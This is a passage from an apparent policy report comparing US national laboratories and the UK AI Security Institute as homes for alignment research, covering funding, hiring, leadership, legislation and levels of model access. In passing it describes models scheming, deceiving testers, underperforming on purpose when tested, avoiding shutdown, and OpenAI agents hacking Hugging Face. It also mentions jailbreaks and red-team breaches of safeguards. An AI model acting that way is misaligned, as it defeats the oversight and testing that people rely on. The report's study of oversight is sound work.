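AT&T therefore stopped managing Sandia for much the same reason that it lost patience with basic research. The arrangement would also be awkward to copy for AI. AT&T did not sell nuclear weapons, so Sandia had no power over AT&T's products. If OpenAI or Google managed a public alignment laboratory at cost, the company would be managing researchers whose findings might delay its own releases. A university or an organisation like Battelle would be a safer choice.

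### Who owns, who employs and who sets the pay

Sandia is still government-owned and contractor-operated, as are all of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which federal employees run.

1. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment. The Energy Department decides the laboratory's missions and pays its costs from money that Congress appropriates.
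2. The department invites bids to manage the laboratory, and companies, universities and non-profits compete, often in teams. In December 2016 a subsidiary of Honeywell won Sandia. Schneidmiller, in *No Protests Filed Against Sandia Lab Contract Award*, valued the deal at $2.6 billion a year over a decade, if the government took up every option. At least two other teams had bid, one of them made up of Lockheed Martin and three universities.
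3. The winner runs the laboratory through a separate company, which employs the staff. When the contract changes hands, most people stay where they are and get a new employer.
4. That company sets salaries. The department approves the pay plan and the yearly budget for raises, and reimburses the cost.
5. The department grades the contractor's performance and pays it a fee. Sandia National Laboratories' *Lockheed Martin and DOE agree to new Sandia National Labs operations contract* gives the fee for fiscal year 1999 as $15.9 million, about 1 percent of a $1.5 billion budget.

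The laboratory's scientists are not civil servants, so civil-service rules on hiring and pay do not apply to them. A federal agency usually has to advertise a post, rank the applicants by a set procedure and pay on the General Schedule, whose highest salary was $195,200 in 2025. A laboratory can approach the person it wants and make an offer. Federal contracting rules limit how much of each employee's pay the government will reimburse, but that limit is above $600,000. The department also compares the laboratory's pay with that of similar employers. A laboratory still can't match what an AI company pays a leading researcher, but it can compete with a good university, which a civil-service institute often cannot.

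The contract protects staff when the manager changes, but not from funding cuts by Congress, which funds the laboratories year by year. Contractors also have not kept the freedom that AT&T had. In 2012 a National Research Council committee described the relationship between the weapons laboratories and their federal overseers as broken and criticized intrusive oversight. Lockheed's contract already included yearly performance objectives, to which scientists can contribute little if their work is five years from a result.

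The same type of contract could make a laboratory independent of the companies it studies. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that federally funded research centres check the government's classified assessments of AI models' hacking abilities. It notes that the centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for funding. The proposal concerns four centres linked to the Defense Department, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, but the Energy Department's laboratories have a similar legal status. Financial independence helps less if the developer can still withdraw the model.

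### The money a director can spend on staff ideas

Most of a laboratory's money is for a specific purpose, such as a particular warhead or telescope. Laboratory-directed research is an exception: each programme pays a small percentage of its funding into a common fund, which the director spends on research that staff propose.

Federal law requires Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to put between 5 and 7 percent of their national-security money from the Energy Department into this fund. The ceiling for the other laboratories is 6 percent. The total across all the laboratories has been well above half a billion dollars a year since about 2020. If all of the $2.6 billion a year in Honeywell's Sandia contract counted toward the requirement, Sandia's fund would be between $130 million and $182 million a year.

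Scientists usually answer a yearly call with short proposals, and panels of their colleagues ask the best applicants for fuller ones. The panels judge technical merit and relevance to the laboratory's missions. The director then chooses which projects to fund, and a federal field office must agree before work starts. A project normally lasts no more than three years, and nobody may use the money to supplement work that Congress already funds.

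In the early 2000s this kind of money helped physicists at Los Alamos find a way to detect smuggled uranium. Cosmic rays produce muons, particles that reach the ground and pass easily through a lorry. Uranium is dense and has heavy atoms, so it deflects muons more than steel does, and detectors above and below the lorry can reveal a hidden lump without artificial radiation. The physicists published the idea in *Nature* in 2003, and a company later built scanners that used it.

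The laboratories also point out that the fund supports about half of their postdoctoral researchers at the weapons sites, and accounts for a share of papers and patents several times larger than its share of the budget. These figures make the programme look better than it is, because it pays people to write papers while many of their colleagues do classified engineering that they could never publish. A congressionally chartered commission nonetheless endorsed the programme in 2015 and wanted its ceiling raised.

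A director who cared about alignment could use the fund to start a research group without a new law. If each researcher costs half a million dollars a year with overheads, a group of fifty would cost $25 million a year, less than a fifth of the lower estimate for Sandia. But because of the fund's three-year limit, someone else in government would have to pay for the group from the fourth year.

### The Genesis Mission

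The Energy Department's main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, is instead meant to double the productivity of American science within a decade. President Donald Trump created it by executive order in November 2025. The department is building a platform that connects the laboratories' supercomputers, data and instruments with AI systems. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who leads the mission, expects AI agents to propose hypotheses, design experiments, run simulations and analyse the results, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). The partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

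Funding began within weeks. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported $320 million in awards that December, largely to national laboratories. By June 2026 the department had received more than 5,000 proposals from universities and other institutions, which Gil called a department record. In July it chose nearly 300 projects, and *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) described several agencies contributing to the programme. A last round in October brought the first year's total to 297, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026).

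The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists the July projects under energy, discovery science and national security. An AI safety project could fit under national security, but AI safety is not one of the programme's aims. "It's AI for something — for science, for engineering," Gil says in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. His teams do attack their own platform with AI to find weaknesses, but this is sensible computer security and has little to do with why a model might deceive its operators. Speaking in February about researchers who worry that AI is advancing too fast, he expected progress in fusion and quantum computing to win them over.

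The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Department of Energy that oversees the three weapons laboratories, focuses on classified AI development and on managing the data for it, according to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026).

Genesis also shows how insecure a large federal programme can be. It rests on an executive order, which the next president can revoke. Gil said that it needs more money from Congress and a bipartisan law to last (Axios, 2026, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*). In November he denied reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). That month, after fiscal 2027 had already begun, senators released a draft bill that would give the whole department $54.2 billion for the year (Defense Daily, *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would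 Spend More Than House on NNSA*).

### A frontier model at Los Alamos

OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved the machine to a classified network. Government users normally send questions to a model on the company's computers, but nobody may send nuclear secrets to a commercial data centre, so the model's weights went to the laboratory.

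Almost no other public body has come this close to Bell's kind of access. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor-and-graphics chips, far too few to train a frontier model today but plenty to run one and study its internal activations. An interpretability researcher, who tries to work out what computations inside a model produce its answers, would need roughly this equipment.

But having the weights on site does not give a laboratory permission to study the model itself. OpenAI and Los Alamos presented the model as a tool for the laboratories' own science and security work. Studying how the model came to behave as it does is a different use, and OpenAI would presumably have to agree to it. Models also become outdated quickly. To learn whether deception grows with scale, a laboratory needs a series of models, preferably with copies saved during training, rather than a single installed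 one.

### Safety work at the laboratories

The NNSA's best-known AI safety project is about misuse. In 2024 Anthropic asked the agency to test whether Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Only people with the right clearances can judge this properly, because they know which apparently harmless details are dangerous. In August 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA announced that they had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into worrying and harmless ones.

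The NNSA could not share secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations with the NNSA. So the NNSA's experts wrote a list of warning signs that they could share, and Anthropic's engineers used it to build the classifier. The partners tested the classifier on about 300 artificial conversations that they had generated. It caught 94.8 percent of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

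That test was small and used invented examples, and real conversations were harder to classify. News from the Middle East set off false alarms, which Anthropic corrected by looking at groups of related conversations together. Still, the project solved a practical problem that any public laboratory would face, which is how to let a company use classified knowledge without revealing it. The project did not address alignment, because the classifier stops people from getting dangerous help from a model and works the same way whether or not the model has aims of its own.

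Other laboratories work in related fields. Oak Ridge opened a Center for AI Security Research in 2023 to study how attackers can fool or corrupt AI systems. Los Alamos formed a group to assess AI risks in 2024 and worked with OpenAI to test how much a model helps people with laboratory biology. Livermore scientists and university colleagues have studied whether compressing a language model to reduce the computing resources it needs makes it less trustworthy. Of these projects, the Livermore work comes closest to studying how a model's construction affects its behaviour.

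None of this amounts to an alignment programme. The laboratories do not appear to publish separate staff numbers or budgets for alignment or interpretability, so an outsider cannot tell whether ten people or a hundred work on them, but the contrast with Genesis is clear either way.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill on 29 September 2025 that would give the department a much larger part in AI safety. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an evaluation programme within 90 days. The programme would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the secretary could change that definition only with Congress's approval.

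Every developer of such a system would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The programme would offer classified tests for dangers including loss of control and "scheming behavior" (such as models hiding their abilities or trying to avoid being shut down). It would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. Within 360 days the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

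The bill would let the secretary demand a model's weights and training data without depending on a company's goodwill. No law has ever required a company to give these to a public laboratory. However, developers would only have to participate in the testing, not pass it. A company whose model schemed in every test could still release it, as long as the company had supplied what the secretary asked for. The release ban also does not cover a company's internal use of a model, although developers would have to give the secretary information from the start of a training run.

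The bill is an even weaker foundation for research. It provides no funding, and although it directs the programme to measure how likely accidents are, it doesn't mention finding out what causes them. Still, people with the weights and training data for a series of frontier models could do excellent research if they were allowed to. A short amendment authorising and funding that research might be worth more to alignment than the rest of the bill.

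An earlier, related bill, the Department of Energy AI Act of 2024, would have combined AI risk evaluation with $2.4 billion a year for AI in science and national security. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct. The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, showed no further action by June 2026.

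Interest revived that summer after OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face. In September the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The House speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act before the November elections. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

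Democrats then won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a party eager to act on AI but undecided about how. S. 2938 will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it in the few weeks before the old Congress ends, so its sponsors will probably have to start again. They will also face a competing bill, the Frontier Act, which the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting. It would give responsibility for AI security to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026), which already houses CAISI.

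### Would alignment research survive there?

The laboratories have experience with work that takes decades, and they already put theorists, programmers and engineers on the same projects. A frontier AI group could adopt this practice, which it would have to establish from scratch in a ministry. The more serious doubts are about the purpose of those teams' work.

Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos exist to keep nuclear weapons safe and reliable, and a director short of money or computing time will serve that mission first. A laboratory can still sustain fundamental research if it needs the results, as AT&T did. A weapons laboratory that wants to trust AI with classified work needs to know whether the model will follow instructions, so its own staff have a use for alignment research. It would have less reason to fund alignment research that it doesn't need for its own systems, such as how to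 control a model far more capable than any it runs.

Political pressure could matter more. The president can dismiss the Energy Secretary at will, and this president has ridiculed the danger that alignment researchers study. The department is quick to follow the White House in smaller matters. Its Genesis announcement in July used the term "AI-driven" discovery, but by October the awards were for "Super Intelligence". Scientists employed by contractors are exempt from the civil service pay scale, but a secretary can still drop their programme.

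The department still buys equipment slowly, though faster than it used to. It ordered Livermore's El Capitan, which became the world's fastest supercomputer, in 2019 and dedicated it in January 2025. An AI company may train several generations of models in that time. For Lux, a new AI machine at Oak Ridge, the department and the chip maker AMD planned on about six months. The department got this speed by sharing the cost and the computing power with companies, and it gave up some independence in doing so.

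The laboratories may find it harder to hire AI specialists than to get computers. A clearance for nuclear secrets normally requires US citizenship and months of checks, and a large share of AI graduate students at American universities are not US citizens. Those who qualify can earn several times more at a company and would have access to newer models there. The laboratories have many physicists and applied mathematicians who could learn the field, and some of alignment's open problems would suit them, but they would need a few experienced people to learn from.

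Berkeley does no classified research, and Argonne, near Chicago, is mostly open, so a group at either could publish much as a university does. But the frontier model whose weights a laboratory has installed runs on a classified network at Los Alamos. Scientists there may be unable to discuss it, and those at Berkeley may have only open-weight models to study. For scientists to study a frontier model and publish freely, the department would have to persuade a developer to put current weights on a secure but unclassified machine, and to agree beforehand that the scientists decide what to publish.

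## The UK AI Security Institute: money, hiring and place in government

The US national laboratories have decades of experience with fundamental research but do little of it on AI safety. The British government set up the AI Security Institute to work only on AI safety. The institute is young and well funded, and it is closer to the head of government than any American laboratory is. It has no founding statute, so ministers can rename it, move it or change its remit without asking Parliament, and since 2025 they have done all three.

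### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary announced what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth soon became its chair. That November, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI industry, stayed with policy officials in the parent department.

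In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised that the new institute would "conduct fundamental research on how to keep people safe". The department gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving "foundational" safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. It wanted the research because it thought evaluations might have basic limits as a way of assessing risk, and that governing AI would take more than knowing the risks.

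The department committed the institute to fundamental research only where others had neglected a promising direction. Its examples included the effects of training models on synthetic data, ways to reduce the filter bubbles that personalised assistants create, and good practice for open-source releases. None of these addresses why a model acquires its aims. The paper mentions models that deceive their operators or resist human control, but only as behaviours to test for. Still, a public laboratory has good reason to do research that companies and universities neglect, and the rule left room for the alignment research that the institute later took up.

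The department also said the institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. These limits made it easier for companies to cooperate but left the institute dependent on their goodwill.

### How much money, and until when

The published figures for the institute's funding overlap, and anyone who adds them all up will count some of the money twice.

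The initial £100 million was for the taskforce. In the founding paper, the government then promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed that much. The promised yearly amount was therefore whatever the taskforce received in 2024–25, not £100 million.

The Treasury's Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, allocated £240 million to the institute out of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers the financial years 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the institute's share covers the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year and runs out in March 2030.

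The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. That would come to £264 million over four years, slightly more than the £240 million settlement. The £66 million may be the budget for a single year, perhaps the one before the new settlement began, or it may include money from another source. This small gap matters less than the mistake of treating the two figures as separate funds, as Mint seems to do when it credits the institute with £240 million in 2025 "and an annual budget of about £66 million". As a rough check, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, puts CAISI's budget at about $10 million a year, or one-eighth of the British budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million, or £60 million, a year.

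The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article of May 2026, gives a larger figure of £360 million in government money. This must be a total over several years. It happens to equal the £240 million plus the £120 million that the government added later, but the article appeared five months before the government announced the extra £120 million.

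The government announced the extra £120 million on 24 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the chancellor, John Healey, included it in his Budget four days later. The reports do not give the period the money covers. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to about £100 million a year. If it spends everything in one year, its budget will triple and then fall back. Even spending would be far more useful to a research group.

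techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, puts the Budget's whole AI security package at more than £415 million, including £165 million for biosecurity and £60 million for the first phase of a "National Cyber Shield". Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) adds £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. That unit could spare the institute some emergency work, though it will probably compete with the institute for staff. These announcements don't reserve any of the £120 million for fundamental research.

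A researcher who joined the institute in December 2026 could therefore count on its budget for a little over three years. This is more than the US national laboratories can offer, but less than the five to ten years that a fundamental project may need. A later chancellor can also reopen a Spending Review settlement, because it is not a contract.

The institute does not have to buy its largest machines from this budget, because it has priority access to public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. The government is spending more than £1.5 billion on these supercomputers.

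### Who works there

The institute has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times counted "roughly 100 employees" in total, which looks too low. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, about a strategy official leaving the institute, describes the institute growing from dozens of staff to hundreds over two years.

To hire technical staff, the institute had to get around civil service pay limits. British departments assign each job a grade with a narrow salary band. In 2025 the institute's adverts for technical staff added a "technical talent allowance" to the ordinary salary, which raised pay without changing the grades. At the junior end, the allowance raised a base salary of about £36,000 to a total of between £65,000 and £75,000. At the top, the base was about £69,000 and the allowance about £76,000, for a total of £145,000,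 more than twice the base.

Companies still paid much more. Anthropic advertised interpretability research jobs in San Francisco at $315,000 to $560,000 that year, or very roughly £240,000 to £420,000, before any shares. The bottom of that range is well above the institute's maximum. The civil service pension is generous but makes up little of the difference.

The institute could afford to pay more. A hundred people on the top package would cost £14.5 million a year, less than a quarter of £66 million, and most staff earn less than the top package. Pay is constrained by what a government department can justify giving a specialist when ministers and permanent secretaries earn about the same or not much more. An American-style contractor-run laboratory, or a body at arm's length from ministers, would have more freedom to set pay.

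Some people turn down the higher salaries to work at the institute. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team broke through the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours and helped the company strengthen them. Few jobs outside the companies let someone his age work so much with unreleased models. Such recruits may be harder to keep once they are older and have families.

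Davies's appointment also shows that the nationality rules are flexible. Civil service posts are normally open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and to some Europeans with the right to live in Britain, but the institute encouraged other people to apply too in its job adverts. Security clearance can be the harder requirement. All civil servants need a basic check of identity and criminal record. The institute preferred recruits who could also pass the counter-terrorist check, which normally requires about three years' residence in Britain. The higher check, for regular access to secret material, normally requires about five. An alignment researcher who has just arrived from California may therefore be able to start work but not to see all the material available to a colleague from GCHQ. The institute can still recruit from a much wider pool than an American weapons laboratory can.

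The law makes hiring slower at the institute than at a company. Civil servants must win their posts on merit in fair and open competition, which means an advert, a sift of applications and a scored interview before the checks begin. A recruitment campaign can easily last several months. There are exceptions for temporary appointments and for people on loan, and the institute's founding paper set out plans for companies and charities to second staff to it. Secondment is quicker, but a researcher on loan from an AI company may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses their employer.

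The institute has also offered many technical posts on fixed-term contracts, often of about two years. These contracts suit people who want to work in government briefly between other jobs. They suit fundamental research badly, because it can take much longer than two years, as the mercury clock did, and people on short contracts will sensibly choose problems they can finish before they leave.

Most publicly known departures have been of managers. Brigit Goebelbecker, the strategy official, left to run the Cooperative AI Foundation from October 2026. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back from her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remained as vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. In mid-2026 the institute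 still listed Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as its research director. Between them, they had previously led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Keeping them matters more to a research programme than a change of director.

### From safety to security

Labour won the July 2024 general election, and the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 he told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," he said in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

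In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department would handle. This was a change from the founding paper, which had put biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's first four areas of evaluation. Kyle also added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

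Alignment research continued under the institute's new name. Kyle ended his letter by saying that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government should not ignore this possibility. The institute continued to list alignment and control among its research areas, along with social research on AI's influence on people and its effects on society. The new name therefore hurt alignment research less than critics of the word "security" might have expected. It may even have helped, because a minister can defend a national security budget more easily than one for a risk that many voters think remote.

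The same letter is also the clearest evidence of how little formal independence the institute has. A minister removed one line of research from its remit and added another with only a speech and a letter. Alignment researchers gained from his decision, but the next minister may not agree with it.

### Three directors in three years

The founding director, Oliver Ilott, had helped run the prime minister's private office. In August 2025 he was promoted to interim head of all AI policy in the department, and he remained responsible for the institute. Adam Beaumont, the former chief AI officer of GCHQ, replaced him as the institute's interim director that autumn.

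Transformer wrote in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that the appointment appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security. MLex called it a step towards defence "and away from safety" in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*. Alignment and control were still on the institute's list of research areas while Beaumont was in charge, so the list doesn't support MLex's claim. He had run an AI research laboratory, and he talked of building an authority that would last for decades. He left after about a year to return to GCHQ.

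Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026. He had advised the Conservative education secretary Michael Gove, run the digital side of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, and founded a company that helped people with their household bills. As Sunak's AI adviser until July 2024, he led the work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the institute. The Labour government had already brought him back in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). His appointment by a Labour government suggests the institute has supporters in both main parties, which may protect it better than anything in its founding paper.

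UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. He had been with the organisation since the taskforce and had most recently run its research unit, which partly makes up for de Zoete's lack of a scientific background. The institute still falls short of Mervin Kelly's rule about who should manage research, because a political adviser and a career official now run it and the scientists set its technical direction from one level down. By early December 2026, the new leadership had been in place for less than four months and the research programme had not visibly changed.

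### The department disappears

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and within weeks abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department and digital services to the culture department. *Machinery of Government changes*, a government fact sheet first published on 22 July, assigns responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. The government also created an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This taskforce deals with AI strategy, growth and public services, and is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce despite the shared name.

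In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a piece for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop called the break-up a mistake. She argued that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in lost productivity and new computer systems, and that they distract officials for a long time. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now had duties split between two departments. Dunlop was writing about the whole department and did not discuss the institute's research.

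Little seems to have changed for the researchers at first. They kept the same programme and, as far as the announcements show, the same budget. At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of the abolished department. The slower effects may matter more, because the institute no longer shares a department with the British science budget and the officials who fund universities. It now works alongside officials who deal with the prime minister's immediate priorities.

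### What closeness to the prime minister buys

On 29 November 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) gave Burnham an assessment of where AI was heading. Burnham cited it to a committee of senior MPs the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the main conclusion: the institute believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". It also said "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

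Burnham promised to make control of AI the main goal of Britain's year at the head of the G20 group of large economies. Few research organisations get a head of government to act on their findings within a day. The institute now has the kind of user John Pierce thought research needed. The letter was also a good argument for fundamental research, since a government that knows its safety techniques may fail has a reason to pay for better ones. The institute's closeness to government probably helped it get the £120 million too. When American officials reportedly asked companies in September to withhold new models from the institute, British ministers negotiated to get access back.

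The same facts also support the opposite reading, because a prime minister who relies on the institute will keep asking it questions, mostly about the latest model or attack. The institute can answer these well by running evaluations. In April 2026 it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. This was useful work, but an organisation praised for answering that quickly may find it hard to protect researchers who need years to produce results.

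Closeness can also make it hard to tell scientific advice from politics. From August 2025 until September 2026 Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. A reader could reasonably wonder whether someone in both jobs was reporting the evidence or helping to sell a policy. Nothing suggests that ministers shaped the November letter, and the hedge in its main conclusion reads more like a scientist's than a politician's. But its message suited a prime minister who was about to propose international rules. The harder case would be a finding that embarrassed him, such as evidence that a model his growth plans depended on was unsafe. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as demands for regulation grew.

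For fundamental research, I put more weight on the second reading. The institute as a whole has gained money and influence, but its least urgent work would lose the most time and attention. A separate research unit with its own budget would reduce that loss, and the director could create one without a new law.

### No law of its own

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of a government department, and it is not a separate legal body. The government created it with a policy paper, so no statute defines its purpose, protects its director from dismissal or requires companies to show it anything. At the Bureau of Standards, Allen Astin had the support of a statutory committee. The institute has an advisory board that includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, but the board has no statutory basis and ministers could dissolve it at any time.

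The lack of a statute also leaves the institute's duties to Parliament vague. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for the committee's inquiry into AI and the workforce. Almost two months passed without a confirmed meeting, and the institute then offered a date when MPs would be away at their party conferences. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained in a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September that public institutions should not treat Parliament in this way (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He asked for a date in a sitting week and a reply by 15 September.

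The request may have been lost because the institute changed both its department and its director during those weeks. Even so, in November the prime minister had a four-page letter in hand the day before he faced MPs, and the contrast is uncomfortable. A body that answers mainly to the prime minister has few other supporters if he loses interest in it.

In November 2024 Kyle said that a planned AI bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers, but he left the department in September 2025 without introducing it. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough and whether he was considering new statutory requirements (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

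Narayan answered part of that in a speech on 12 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, that would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents, including cases where people lose control of a system. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". As reported, the plans would also not establish the institute in law.

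A statute could state that the institute's purpose includes fundamental research, let the director decide what to publish, and require ministers to give Parliament their reasons for any change to the remit. It could do this without making the institute a regulator. Ministers would lose some of the freedom that let them build the institute so quickly, and their successors would find it harder to close.

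## How the UK institute gets access to frontier models, and lost some of it in 2026

The AI Security Institute has no statutory powers, so it can test only the models that companies choose to share. In 2026 the US government began to influence that choice. How much this harms fundamental research depends on which kind of access is affected, because evaluators and alignment researchers need different kinds.

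### Five levels of access

A developer can offer outsiders anything from a chat window to the model's weights and training data, as *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) notes. In the earlier example of the model that deceives its testers in four trials out of a hundred, each further level of access lets researchers learn more about the deception.

1. Public interface. Researchers type requests and read the answers, as any customer can. They can measure how often the model deceives people in ordinary use. They cannot tell whether the model rarely tries to deceive or the company's filters catch most of its attempts.
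2. Interface with safeguards reduced. The company switches off its filters, or supplies a version that it has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers can now measure what the model does when nobody is blocking it. They cannot rule out that the model is doing badly on purpose because it has noticed the test.
3. Fine-tuning. Researchers train the finished model further on their own examples. If a small amount of training makes the model far better at a task, it probably had the ability all along and was not showing it. But they see only the change in behaviour, and cannot find out which computations inside the model produced it.
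4. White-box access. Researchers read the model's internal activations while it answers, and alter them. If suppressing one pattern of activity stops the deception, that pattern is part of the cause. They cannot find out when the pattern formed, or which part of the training produced it.
5. Training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the company saved during training. Researchers can find the point at which the deception first appeared and look at what the model was learning then. They still cannot tell whether a different training method would have prevented it. To answer that, somebody has to train the model again, which takes the company's training code and a great deal of computing power.

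How early researchers get a model and how deeply they can examine it are separate matters, and *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) covers them under separate headings. A tester may use a closed model weeks before the public does without ever seeing its internals. Anyone with a large enough computer can study the internals of an open-weight model, but only after its release. Evaluators mostly need early access, because they want to find dangers before customers do, while alignment researchers mostly need deep access and can often wait for it.

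### What the companies have shared

In December 2026 the institute published tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It has also had early access to several companies' models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the AI Security Institute has had more than interface access. A parliamentary question in January 2026 concerned early access to the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such access, for commercial and security reasons. The institute also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The company said the two would share proprietary models, data and ideas under the memorandum,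 which could mean more than interface access. The institute may therefore have had undisclosed fine-tuning or white-box access to some closed models. On the public evidence, it is safest to credit it only with interface access, with and without safeguards.

All of this rests on voluntary agreements. The companies benefit because skilled people attack their models for free and report the weaknesses. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but point out that it relies on the companies' goodwill. A company can narrow its agreement or stop cooperating without breaking any British law.

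### June to December 2026

On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, and Anthropic suggested that the cause was a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

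The order's terms would have covered most of the institute's staff, although it was not aimed at the institute. It showed that an American department could end British testers' access overnight, whatever they had agreed with the company.

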